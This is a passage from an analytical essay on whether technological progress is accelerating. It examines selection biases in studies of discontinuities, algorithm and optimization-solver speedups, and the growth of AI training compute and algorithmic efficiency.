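Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer a reason why technologies improve at different rates. In their model, inventors combine existing ideas, which produces exponential growth, but new ideas are harder to use in products whose parts interact strongly. For example, an engine part that gives off more heat may force changes elsewhere in the engine, while programmers can often replace one software module without changing the rest.

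The highest estimates deserve the least trust. Basnet and Magee reported measured rates of 3% to 65% a year for the domains studied by then. Eleven of the 50 largest domains have estimates above 65%, so these come from extending the fitted curve well beyond the measured range. Software is also one of the fields where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. Estimates for other domains can be far off too. The estimate for magnetic storage is 19.5% a year, a third of the rate at which hard disk costs fell in Farmer and Lafond's data. However, the domain may cover more than hard disks, and performance and cost need not improve at the same rate. Changing how patents with several codes are assigned shifts the average estimate by only half a percentage point, but it shifts the estimates for some domains by more than 60 points.

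The 30 measured technologies are a selected group. A technology could be included only if someone had recorded a consistent measure of its performance for decades, which is more likely when there is progress to record. The regression also uses the logarithm of the improvement rate, so its estimated rates are always positive, even for a technology like nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

The estimates also cannot show acceleration, because each domain gets a single rate for the whole period. Calculating centrality separately for each decade would not solve this, because the scale ranks patents against others from the same year, so the average patent scores about 0.5 every year. A domain could move up relative to the others, but if all technologies doubled their pace together, the scores would stay the same.

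### Sudden jumps

Progress can also come in abrupt steps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such steps in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend it came. For example, if a measure at 600 has been growing by two units a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

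| Type of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of 38 trends |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| More than 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| More than 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

The jumps in the last row came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

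These shares are far too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, personal contacts and a cash bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. It had not fully examined about fifty of the suggestions. The group treats its figures as a loose upper bound. A separate check, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, which would be 8% of technologies instead of 32%.

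Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slowly improving technologies. A sudden halving of cost counts as a ten-year jump in a technology that improves by 7% a year, but only a 1.4-year jump for transistors. For a ten-year jump, transistor costs would have to fall 150-fold beyond the trend. So it is unsurprising that the survey found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs.

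A jump raises the level of a trend and acceleration raises its slope, but the two often coincided. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Growth rates do change, but because the survey sought out jumps, it will exaggerate how often.

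Most of the jumps date from after 1800, which may only reflect better records. Grace found no obvious rise in their frequency since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that clearly broke with an earlier trend, seven had happened by 1960. The numbers are small, and people may be slower to nominate recent examples, but general acceleration should have produced more jumps in recent decades.

One of the trends, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, did accelerate for a long time. It followed something close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In the preceding decade, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship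 for about four decades.

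## Speedups in algorithms and solvers

Some calculations that once took days now take seconds, partly because computers are faster and partly because algorithms, the procedures that programs follow, are better. The best-known example comes from the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel, whom the US President's science advisers cited in a 2010 report. He described a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. At those rates, algorithms doubled in speed about once a year and processors every 18 months.

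The planning problem was a linear program, which means finding the lowest cost (or the highest profit) when the cost and all the constraints are weighted sums. The advisers concluded that in many areas, algorithms had improved far more than processors. But a single problem is weak evidence for that, because speedups vary enormously between problems. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) solved nine problems with programs and a computer from around 2001, then with modern ones. The total speedup ranged from a factor of 33 to almost 44,000. They also quote a study of linear programming by Robert Bixby, which covers almost the same years as Grötschel's example. Bixby estimated that algorithms contributed a factor of about 1,000, far below the 43,000 in Grötschel's example. Someone who wants to show how much algorithms matter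 will naturally choose an example from the top of the range.

Researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware in two ways. They can count the operations each algorithm needs for a problem of a given size, which doesn't require a computer, or they can run old and new programs on the same machine.

### Counting operations in 113 families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) counted operations for a much broader sample. They identified 11 subfields of computer science that leading universities teach, such as cryptography and bioinformatics, and chose one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so this gave 57 books. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list, into families, and kept the families that a textbook author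 considered important and that at least one research paper addressed. They excluded algorithms that give only approximate answers.

The result was 113 families with an average of 1.44 improvements each after the first algorithm. An improvement had to reduce how fast the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem, n. One family finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum:

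| Date | Operations | List of 1,000 numbers | List of 1 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 1 billion | 1 billion billion |
| By 1979 | n² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| By 1979 | n log n | 10,000 | 20 million |
| 1982 | n | 1,000 | 1 million |

For a million numbers, the work fell by a factor of a trillion in five years. It has not fallen since, and it cannot fall much further, because any algorithm has to read every number at least once. Other families of algorithms also improved in a few large jumps. For example, algorithms published in two 1971 papers cut the time needed to build an optimal search tree from exponential to n log n, and nobody has found a better exact method since.

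The rate of progress depends on problem size. Sherry and Thompson compared each algorithm family's average yearly improvement with that of processors on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families barely improved at any of these sizes. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. These rates are hard to interpret because the original algorithms were too slow to use on problems of this size.

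This dependence on size can make progress seem to accelerate even when nobody is inventing anything. Replacing an n² algorithm with an n log n one cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 50,000 for a million. If a company's data grow from a thousand items to a million, the speedup from using an n log n algorithm invented in the 1970s grows 500-fold. To measure progress in the algorithms themselves, we need to hold the problem size fixed.

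In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit, that the easy improvements were gone, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. Their sample excludes approximate methods, so a shift to them would look like a slowdown even if the field as a whole kept improving at the same rate.

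Choosing families from textbooks could reintroduce survivorship bias. A textbook author has more to teach about a problem with several clever solutions than about one on which nobody has made progress, so families that improved were probably more likely to get a chapter. The bias can't be overwhelming, since nearly half of the sample barely improved. Using books from every decade also reduces it, because a problem that seemed important in 1965 stays in the sample even if later authors dropped it. Textbooks may also be slow to include new problems, which would exaggerate the fall in new families. This should matter less for improvements to known families, because Sherry and Thompson also searched research papers for those.

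I worry more about the starting points. The first algorithm in a family is often brute force, so part of the measured gain comes from improving on a naive first attempt. In the table of sums, for a million numbers, the step from n³ to n² accounts for half of the total gain on a log scale.

Counting operations also ignores fixed multipliers, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the actual steps for 65% of the families, and including the multipliers made almost no difference. Matrix multiplication is a known exception. The methods that are fastest in theory have such large multipliers that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

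### The time leap challenge

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old satisfiability (SAT) solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The old team was three solvers from 1996 to 2003, and the new team was three from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. In the table, a problem counts as solved by a team if any of its three solvers solved it.

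| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

By this count, twenty years of progress in hardware and in software contributed equally. The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better individually, solving an average of 94 problems each, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer.

The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. If we upgrade the computer first, hardware adds 37 problems and software adds another 74. If we upgrade the solvers first, software adds 37 and hardware adds 74. Each therefore accounts for a third or two-thirds of the total gain, depending on the order. Modern solvers are also designed for modern computers. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of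 the other two modern solvers.

Fichte and colleagues ran several other solvers, which give a rough history of the field:

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| Satz | 1998 | 7 | 9 |
| SATO | 2000 | 15 | 19 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege (version 4) | 2004 | 45 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling | 2013 | 87 | 186 |
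| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Progress has been uneven. The first big jump came from conflict-driven clause learning, which spread in the late 1990s. When such a solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which choices caused it and records a rule against repeating them. Grasp already did this in 1996. Donald Knuth later programmed the older method and clause learning in the same plain style, so differences in programming skill hardly affect the comparison. On the 2019 computer, the older method solved 4 problems and clause learning solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised these numbers to 45 and 104.

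The counts jumped again between 2004 and 2008, after which those on the new computer barely rose. But there were only 200 problems, so a solver that already solved 178 had little room to improve.

Survivorship bias affects old solvers too. Fichte and colleagues could not get BerkMin, a successful solver from the early 2000s, to run on a modern system, and the source code of siege appears to be lost. The programs people kept were probably better than average, which would make old solvers look stronger and progress look slower.

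### Mathematical programming from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues did a similar comparison for linear programs and for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses a company builds. This restriction makes mixed-integer programs much harder to solve.

To measure the speedup from hardware, they used a routine in the commercial solver CPLEX. The old and new versions took exactly the same number of iterations, so the routine had apparently not changed in twenty years. It ran about 20 times as fast on a modern desktop as on an 870-megahertz Pentium III, or about 10 times as fast when the desktop's other cores were busy.

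To measure the gain from software, they ran solvers from 2000 to 2003 and from 2017 to 2020 on the modern desktop. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on the 56 linear programs that both generations could solve within a day, and about 50 times as fast on 105 mixed-integer programs. Including the hardware gain, the total speedup was about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

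The factor of 50 is not purely algorithmic, because the new solvers could use eight cores and the old mixed-integer solvers only one. The comparison also takes the best of more solvers in the later period (five instead of three for linear programs), but this matters less. If solver speeds have a standard deviation of a factor of three, taking the best of five instead of three adds about 40%, which is small compared with a factor of 9.

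The speedups also leave out the problems that only the new solvers could solve, which Koch and colleagues consider the main achievement. Of the 240 mixed-integer programs in the standard library MIPLIB 2017, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on the modern desktop. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these. Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much. They took between 2 and 24 hours on only 14 problems, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit.

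Progress on an individual problem tends to begin with a jump, when someone finds a way to solve it, usually a better algorithm. Solution times then fall steadily until the problem is easy, and after that only hardware makes much difference. One linear program with 29 million variables was unsolvable when researchers published it in 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and about ten years later a larger computer with modern software solved it in 16.5 hours.

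Averages over many problems hide these jumps. If each problem becomes 1,000 times faster to solve in a single step, at a random time within a twenty-year period, the average speedup over a large set of problems will rise smoothly by about 41% a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) partly attributes how steadily commercial solvers seemed to improve over 21 years to this kind of averaging. It adds that the benchmark used to measure this improvement was designed by the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, and that he had an incentive to show progress.

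Koch and colleagues also list earlier studies of CPLEX. The table compares the average software speedups, with doubling times calculated from them.

| Type of problem | Period | Average speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1987–2001 | about 1,000 | 1.4 years |
| Linear | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| Linear | 2001–2020 (best of several solvers) | 9 | about 6 years |
| Mixed-integer | 1991–2007 | 68 | 2.6 years |
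| Mixed-integer | 1997–2002 | 12 | 1.4 years |
| Mixed-integer | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 4.5 years |
| Mixed-integer | 2001–2020 (best of several solvers) | 50 | about 3.5 years |

For linear programs, the slowdown is probably real. Koch and colleagues think their test problems favored the new solvers, and they found little theoretical progress in linear programming since 2001. Grötschel's example therefore came from an unusually fast period. The trend for mixed-integer programs is less clear because the studies used different problems and different rules for excluding easy ones. None of these figures is evidence that solvers have been improving at an accelerating rate.

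### How the choice of test problems changes the result

The same runs can produce almost any speedup. When a solver fails to finish, researchers have to assign it a time. They usually count the time limit itself, but some count ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to MIPLIB 2017:

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 times the limit | Failure counts as 100 times the limit |
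|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Choosing problems that were hard for the old solver also raises the measured speedup. In the study of CPLEX from 1997 to 2002, the average speedup was 12, but it was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Better algorithms do help most on hard problems, but part of the difference is luck, because reordering a problem's constraints can make it take far longer to solve. A problem that took the old version more than 27 hours may have been an unlucky case, and on average the new version will be luckier on such problems.

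Multiplying the gains from successive versions can exaggerate progress further. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a cumulative 780,000-fold speedup in mixed-integer solvers from 1991 to 2015, excluding hardware gains, which amounts to doubling every 1.2 years. The 2010 report by the President's advisers gave a 30,000-fold speedup for 1991 to 2008, but the direct comparison of CPLEX versions from 1991 and 2007 found a 68-fold speedup.

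For example, suppose there are two groups of problems. The first version upgrade makes group A 100 times faster to solve but leaves group B unsolvable. The second makes group B 100 times faster to solve and leaves group A unchanged. If testers measure each upgrade only on problems that are neither unsolvable nor already easy, they will report a 100-fold speedup twice and multiply the two to get 10,000, even though no problem became more than 100 times faster to solve.

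The direct comparison's factor of 68, by contrast, may be much too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and each failure may have been counted as 30,000 seconds. Even so, there is no good reason to accept 780,000 as the speedup on a typical problem.

The bias most relevant to judging acceleration comes from when the test set was compiled. According to a talk by Koch and colleagues, a problem could enter the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark only if at least one current solver could solve it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules make sense for comparing current solvers, but they select problems that became solvable fairly recently, which biases the benchmark as a measure of historical progress.

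Suppose that, starting in 1990, ten new problems become solvable each year, and each becomes easy ten years later. A library that accepts only problems that are solvable but not yet easy will contain those first solved in the preceding decade.

| Solver from | Problems conquered since 1990 | Share of 2010 library solved | Share of 2020 library solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2005 | 150 | 50% | 0% |
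| 2010 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| 2015 | 250 | 100% | 50% |
| 2020 | 300 | 100% | 100% |

Progress is constant, but the 2020 library shows no progress until 2010 and then a burst. The 2010 library shows a burst a decade earlier, followed by apparent stagnation.

The SAT results resemble those from the 2010 library. Fichte and colleagues took their 200 problems from a set based on competitions in 2009 and 2012. They had rejected an older set because it was too easy for modern solvers, and recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. On the 2019 computer, the number of problems solved nearly doubled between the solvers of 2004 and those of 2008, then levelled off. Solvers may really have improved faster between 2004 and 2008, but this test set would tend to show a jump around then even if they hadn't.

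Real libraries are less strict than the one in my example, and Koch and colleagues found no significant difference in speedups between problems from the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. That comparison covers only problems both generations of solvers could solve, so a library's date probably distorts the share of problems solved more than it distorts the speedup on shared problems. Both measures also favor the new solvers because companies tuned their solvers on the 2010 and 2017 editions, and because Koch and colleagues excluded twelve problems that the new solvers could not solve within six hours. Five problems from the 2003 edition were still unsolved after substantial effort.

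One bias understates solver progress. People build models that current solvers can handle, so a library compiled in any year will omit many useful models that nobody could solve yet. If solvers later make those models practical, tests on the library won't measure the improvement.

### Chess and other early comparisons

In an early survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) recognized many of these difficulties and recommended relying on competitions planned in advance and on problems that people had singled out before the progress happened. In SAT competitions, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year, much more slowly than in surveys whose problems were chosen afterwards. The dates may explain some of the difference, since her competition data ran from 2007 to 2011, just after the jump in the time leap results.

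Chess programs play against each other, so measuring their progress does not depend on a library of problems. Grace found that they gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades. A player with a 50-point advantage has an expected score of about 57%. Grace's estimates of the hardware effect were very noisy but consistent with hardware providing about half of the gain. If so, and if processors doubled in speed every 18 months to two years, each doubling added roughly 40 to 50 points.

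On the Elo scale, progress in chess was steady from the 1960s until about 2008. Grace points out that whether this counts as acceleration depends on the scale. Each doubling of a program's speed multiplies the number of positions it examines but adds roughly the same amount to its rating.

Grace also found that Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) per year for three decades, and about half of the gain again came from hardware. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power rose ten-thousand-fold over the same period, and she could not tell how much of the progress came from it. Mixed-integer programming improved fastest, with some solvers doubling in speed about every year, but she warned that it had attracted attention because of those gains. Overall, she estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much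 as hardware.

### Solvers since 2020

More recent reviews report continued progress but do not settle its pace. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, from hardware and algorithms together. Koch and colleagues' average is at the bottom of that range. The top of the range is not evidence that solvers sped up after 2020, because such figures depend so much on the choice of problems and penalties.

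The field has also gained competitors. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers introduced since 2019 by Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo. Some of these solvers now rank near the top of public benchmarks. Having more entrants tends, on its own, to raise the best results.

The biggest technical change is the use of graphics processors. In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them. The chips were a poor fit because they work best on dense blocks of numbers, and most of the numbers in a large linear program are zeros. Researchers have since developed linear programming methods that use graphics processors effectively. Sherry and Thompson's method would exclude any speedup that comes from spreading the same work over more processors, whereas a timed comparison on a modern computer could attribute the whole speedup to software.

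## Computing power and algorithmic efficiency in AI training

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a huge set of examples. The model's performance depends largely on how many arithmetic operations the training run uses (its training compute) and how much the algorithms achieve with each operation (their algorithmic efficiency). Outsiders can often estimate a single model's training compute, but algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it requires comparing models.

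### How a doubling time of 3.4 months became six

In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post better known as "AI and Compute", reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The first version gave 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. The post's chart runs from AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep neural networks popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that took 300,000 times as much compute. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase over that period.

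OpenAI estimated training compute either by counting the operations in a model's design and multiplying by the number of training examples, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization of about a third. For AlexNet, the two estimates differ by only 7%.

The choice of systems is a bigger concern. The chart includes only systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. An appendix lists important results that used little compute and were left out of the trend. One is the Transformer of June 2017, the design behind today's language models, which took about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute doubles every 14 months on a line from AlexNet to the Transformer, and every 3.3 months on a line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

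*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. The selection criteria were high citation counts, historical importance, major advances and notable practical use. The paper finds that training compute has doubled about every six months since 2010. This is slower than OpenAI's estimate mainly because it covers a different period, not because it includes more systems. Between AlexNet and December 2017, close to OpenAI's period, compute in the same dataset doubles every 3.7 months.

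| Period | Systems | Fitted compute, start to end (operations) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | 31 | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ | 3.7 months |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | 62 | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ | 4.5 months |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | 93 | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² | 5.7 months |

Training compute doubled faster in each half of the record than over the whole. This can happen because the lines fitted to the two halves don't meet. The earlier line ends at 10²¹ operations, and the later one starts at a twentieth of that. DeepMind's Go programs, which used far more compute than almost anything else at the time, fall at the end of the earlier period and make its line steeper. In the full record they fall near the middle, where they raise the line but hardly change its slope.

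Measuring growth from the Go programs onward gives the opposite result. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post, Alex Lyzhov counted about ten doublings of the largest training run from 2015 to 2018 and less than one in the next three years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. The trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, therefore failed to predict new data almost as soon as OpenAI published it.

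Sevilla and colleagues preferred to split the data into two trends. Training compute for very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled every 10 months, while compute for the rest continued to double about every 6 months. They picked out the very large models by eye and chose the numerical cutoff afterwards, so the split is a form of selection. But other cutoffs gave similar doubling times, between 10 and 12 months for the large models.

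Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 300 times less than the older estimates imply. Most of the program's compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, so the new figure may leave those games out. With this figure, training compute doubles every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, almost exactly the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found.

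The fast growth before 2017 remains, though. The next table uses Epoch's current figures for AlexNet and four later systems, each the largest in Epoch's list when it came out.

| System | Date | Training compute (operations) | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | |
| Google's translation system GNMT | Sept 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 7.9 months |
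| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 months |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 months |

Even without the Go programs, the largest training runs grew unusually fast until about 2016, then more slowly. The last two rows are too close to show a change of pace. If the estimate for Grok 4 is off by a factor of two, the final doubling time could be anywhere from 5.0 to 7.8 months.

### A real acceleration around 2010

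Over a longer period, training compute clearly did accelerate. In the data of Sevilla and colleagues, it doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, with a 95% range of 17 to 29 months. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0 months. OpenAI found a similar break when it added older systems to its chart, where compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 makes little difference.

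Selection could hardly have produced a break this large. At the earlier pace, compute would have grown about 110-fold from 2010 to 2022, but at the later pace it grew about 40-million-fold. To explain the difference, selection would have had to inflate the compute of a typical system by an extra factor of more than 300,000. The record includes only 19 systems from before 2010, and minor old papers are hard to find, but Sevilla and colleagues expect that a fuller record would show a slightly longer early doubling time, which would make the acceleration larger.

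Computation per dollar had already been doubling every couple of years, so most of the extra growth had to come from developers spending more to use more chips for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training now rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Their product, 5.2, is close to Epoch's estimate for the annual growth of training compute. On a log scale, spending still accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. A rise in training compute therefore reflects faster growth in spending more than it reflects faster progress in hardware.

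Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) tested whether growth has sped up again since 2010 by comparing several fits, including a hyperbola and two exponentials joined at a breakpoint. The table gives each fit's score on the Bayesian information criterion (lower is better).

| Fit | All notable models | Ten largest models to date, without AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|
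| Simple exponential | 1,352 | 222 |
| Exponential with a breakpoint | 1,358 | 202 |
| Hyperbola | 1,355 | 262 |

Among all notable models, the simple exponential scores best, but the differences are small, and Epoch could not rule out some acceleration. Among the largest models, the hyperbola scores very badly. The breakpoint model scores best there, but it shows growth slowing to 4.2 times a year after 2018. Including the two excluded Go programs lowers that later rate to 3.3 times a year.

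Training compute has grown faster for language models than for AI as a whole, rising 9.5-fold a year among notable language models from the Transformer's introduction in 2017 to May 2024. But language models started far below the largest AI systems of the time and caught up around 2020. After that, growth slowed to about fivefold a year among language models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released. Someone who studied only language models, because they are the most important systems today, would have mistaken this catch-up for faster growth across AI.

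Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year. For all notable models since 2010, its regression gives growth of 4.7-fold a year. Both estimates assume a constant growth rate within their periods.

Epoch also tried to reproduce the training compute of recent models by extrapolating from earlier ones. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming fourfold growth a year, it got 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, half its estimate of the true figure. But Epoch had fitted the growth rate to data that included GPT-4, so this was not a true forecast. Data from before June 2020 gave annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a range that includes Epoch's estimate but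 is wide enough to include many other outcomes.

### Undisclosed training runs

OpenAI's third condition, that there be enough information about a system to estimate its compute, matters much more now than it did in 2018. Epoch AI drops every model without a compute figure. Its database covers more than 2,700 models, but only 428 meet its notability criteria, date from 2010 or later and have a compute figure.

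The gaps are largest at the recent end. Epoch's table of notable models runs to September 2025 but has no entry for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2, all of which had appeared by then. It has 22 models from 2025. By comparison, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China for the whole of that year. (Notability is a judgment too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that Epoch's list is a manual selection, not a census.)

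Many of the recent models in the table have open weights, meaning anyone can download them. Their developers usually publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and outsiders can work out the compute from those. Of the 15 models listed from April 2025 onwards, only Grok 4 used more than 10²⁶ operations. If the missing closed models used more compute than the open ones, the most recent values in the series are too low.

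This bias distorts a short trend much more than a long one. Suppose compute really grows fivefold a year, but missing models make the estimates for the last two years ten times too low. If the data are evenly spread over time, a line fitted to fifteen years will show growth of 4.5-fold a year, while a line fitted to the last four years will show only 2.1-fold. Anyone looking for recent acceleration would use the short fit, and this bias would hide the acceleration.

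Missing data can make the trend in parameter counts look flat. According to Stanford HAI, reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but frontier laboratories have stopped reporting theirs.

Secrecy could also make growth in training compute look faster than it is. A company has more reason to publicize a record-breaking training run than one that used less compute. If its next flagship model takes less compute and the company doesn't disclose this, the decline won't appear on the chart. All of these figures also leave out the trial runs that developers use to choose a model's settings.

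Chip sales provide a check that does not depend on what AI laboratories disclose. Epoch's 2026 page estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. These figures show no sign of a hidden acceleration since 2024. Training runs could still grow faster than chip sales if companies used a larger share of their chips for a single run, but they can't increase that share forever.

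### Early estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much compute it took to train later classifiers to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The amount fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, halving about every 16 months. In translation, the Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

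A fixed goal makes the comparison clear but limits it to small training runs on one task. Some of the gain probably came from improving on a crude early attempt, as with the textbook algorithms.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used a statistical analysis of more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast algorithms improved. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) summarizes this as a threefold gain a year, compared with 1.3-fold for hardware performance per dollar.

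The measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model for loss L was

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year and E is the loss that no amount of scale can remove. The exponents α and β determine how much a larger model or more data helps. The terms with α_year and β_year represent better algorithms, which lower the loss each year even if N and D stay the same.

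For data, the rate of efficiency progress is β_year / β. If a developer cuts the logarithm of D by this amount each year, better algorithms exactly offset the reduction in data. For example, if β is 0.37 and β_year is 0.167, the rate is 0.45 a year, so the same result takes about 36% less data each year.

### Whitfill's selection problem

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, lets them differ. To keep the algebra simple, he leaves out E and the term for parameters. Taking logarithms then gives

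ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than the trend for that year. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. This would cause no bias if ε had nothing to do with D. But laboratories see how well their algorithms work in small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use, so the two are probably related.

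Better algorithms could be associated with either more data or less. Companies with the best algorithms may also have the best data engineering and therefore the largest datasets. The regression then attributes to data the gains that came from better algorithms, so its estimate of β is too high and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. Alternatively, a company with better algorithms may be able to lead the market with less data and see no reason to pay for more. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

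Whitfill derives the size of the bias for a large sample. Let g be the true rate of progress, s the yearly growth in the logarithm of D, V the variance of ln D around its time trend, and C the covariance of ln D with ε. His result simplifies to

estimated rate = (gV − sC) / (V + C)

When C = 0, the estimate equals g. A positive C lowers the estimate, and a negative C raises it as long as V + C does not fall below zero.

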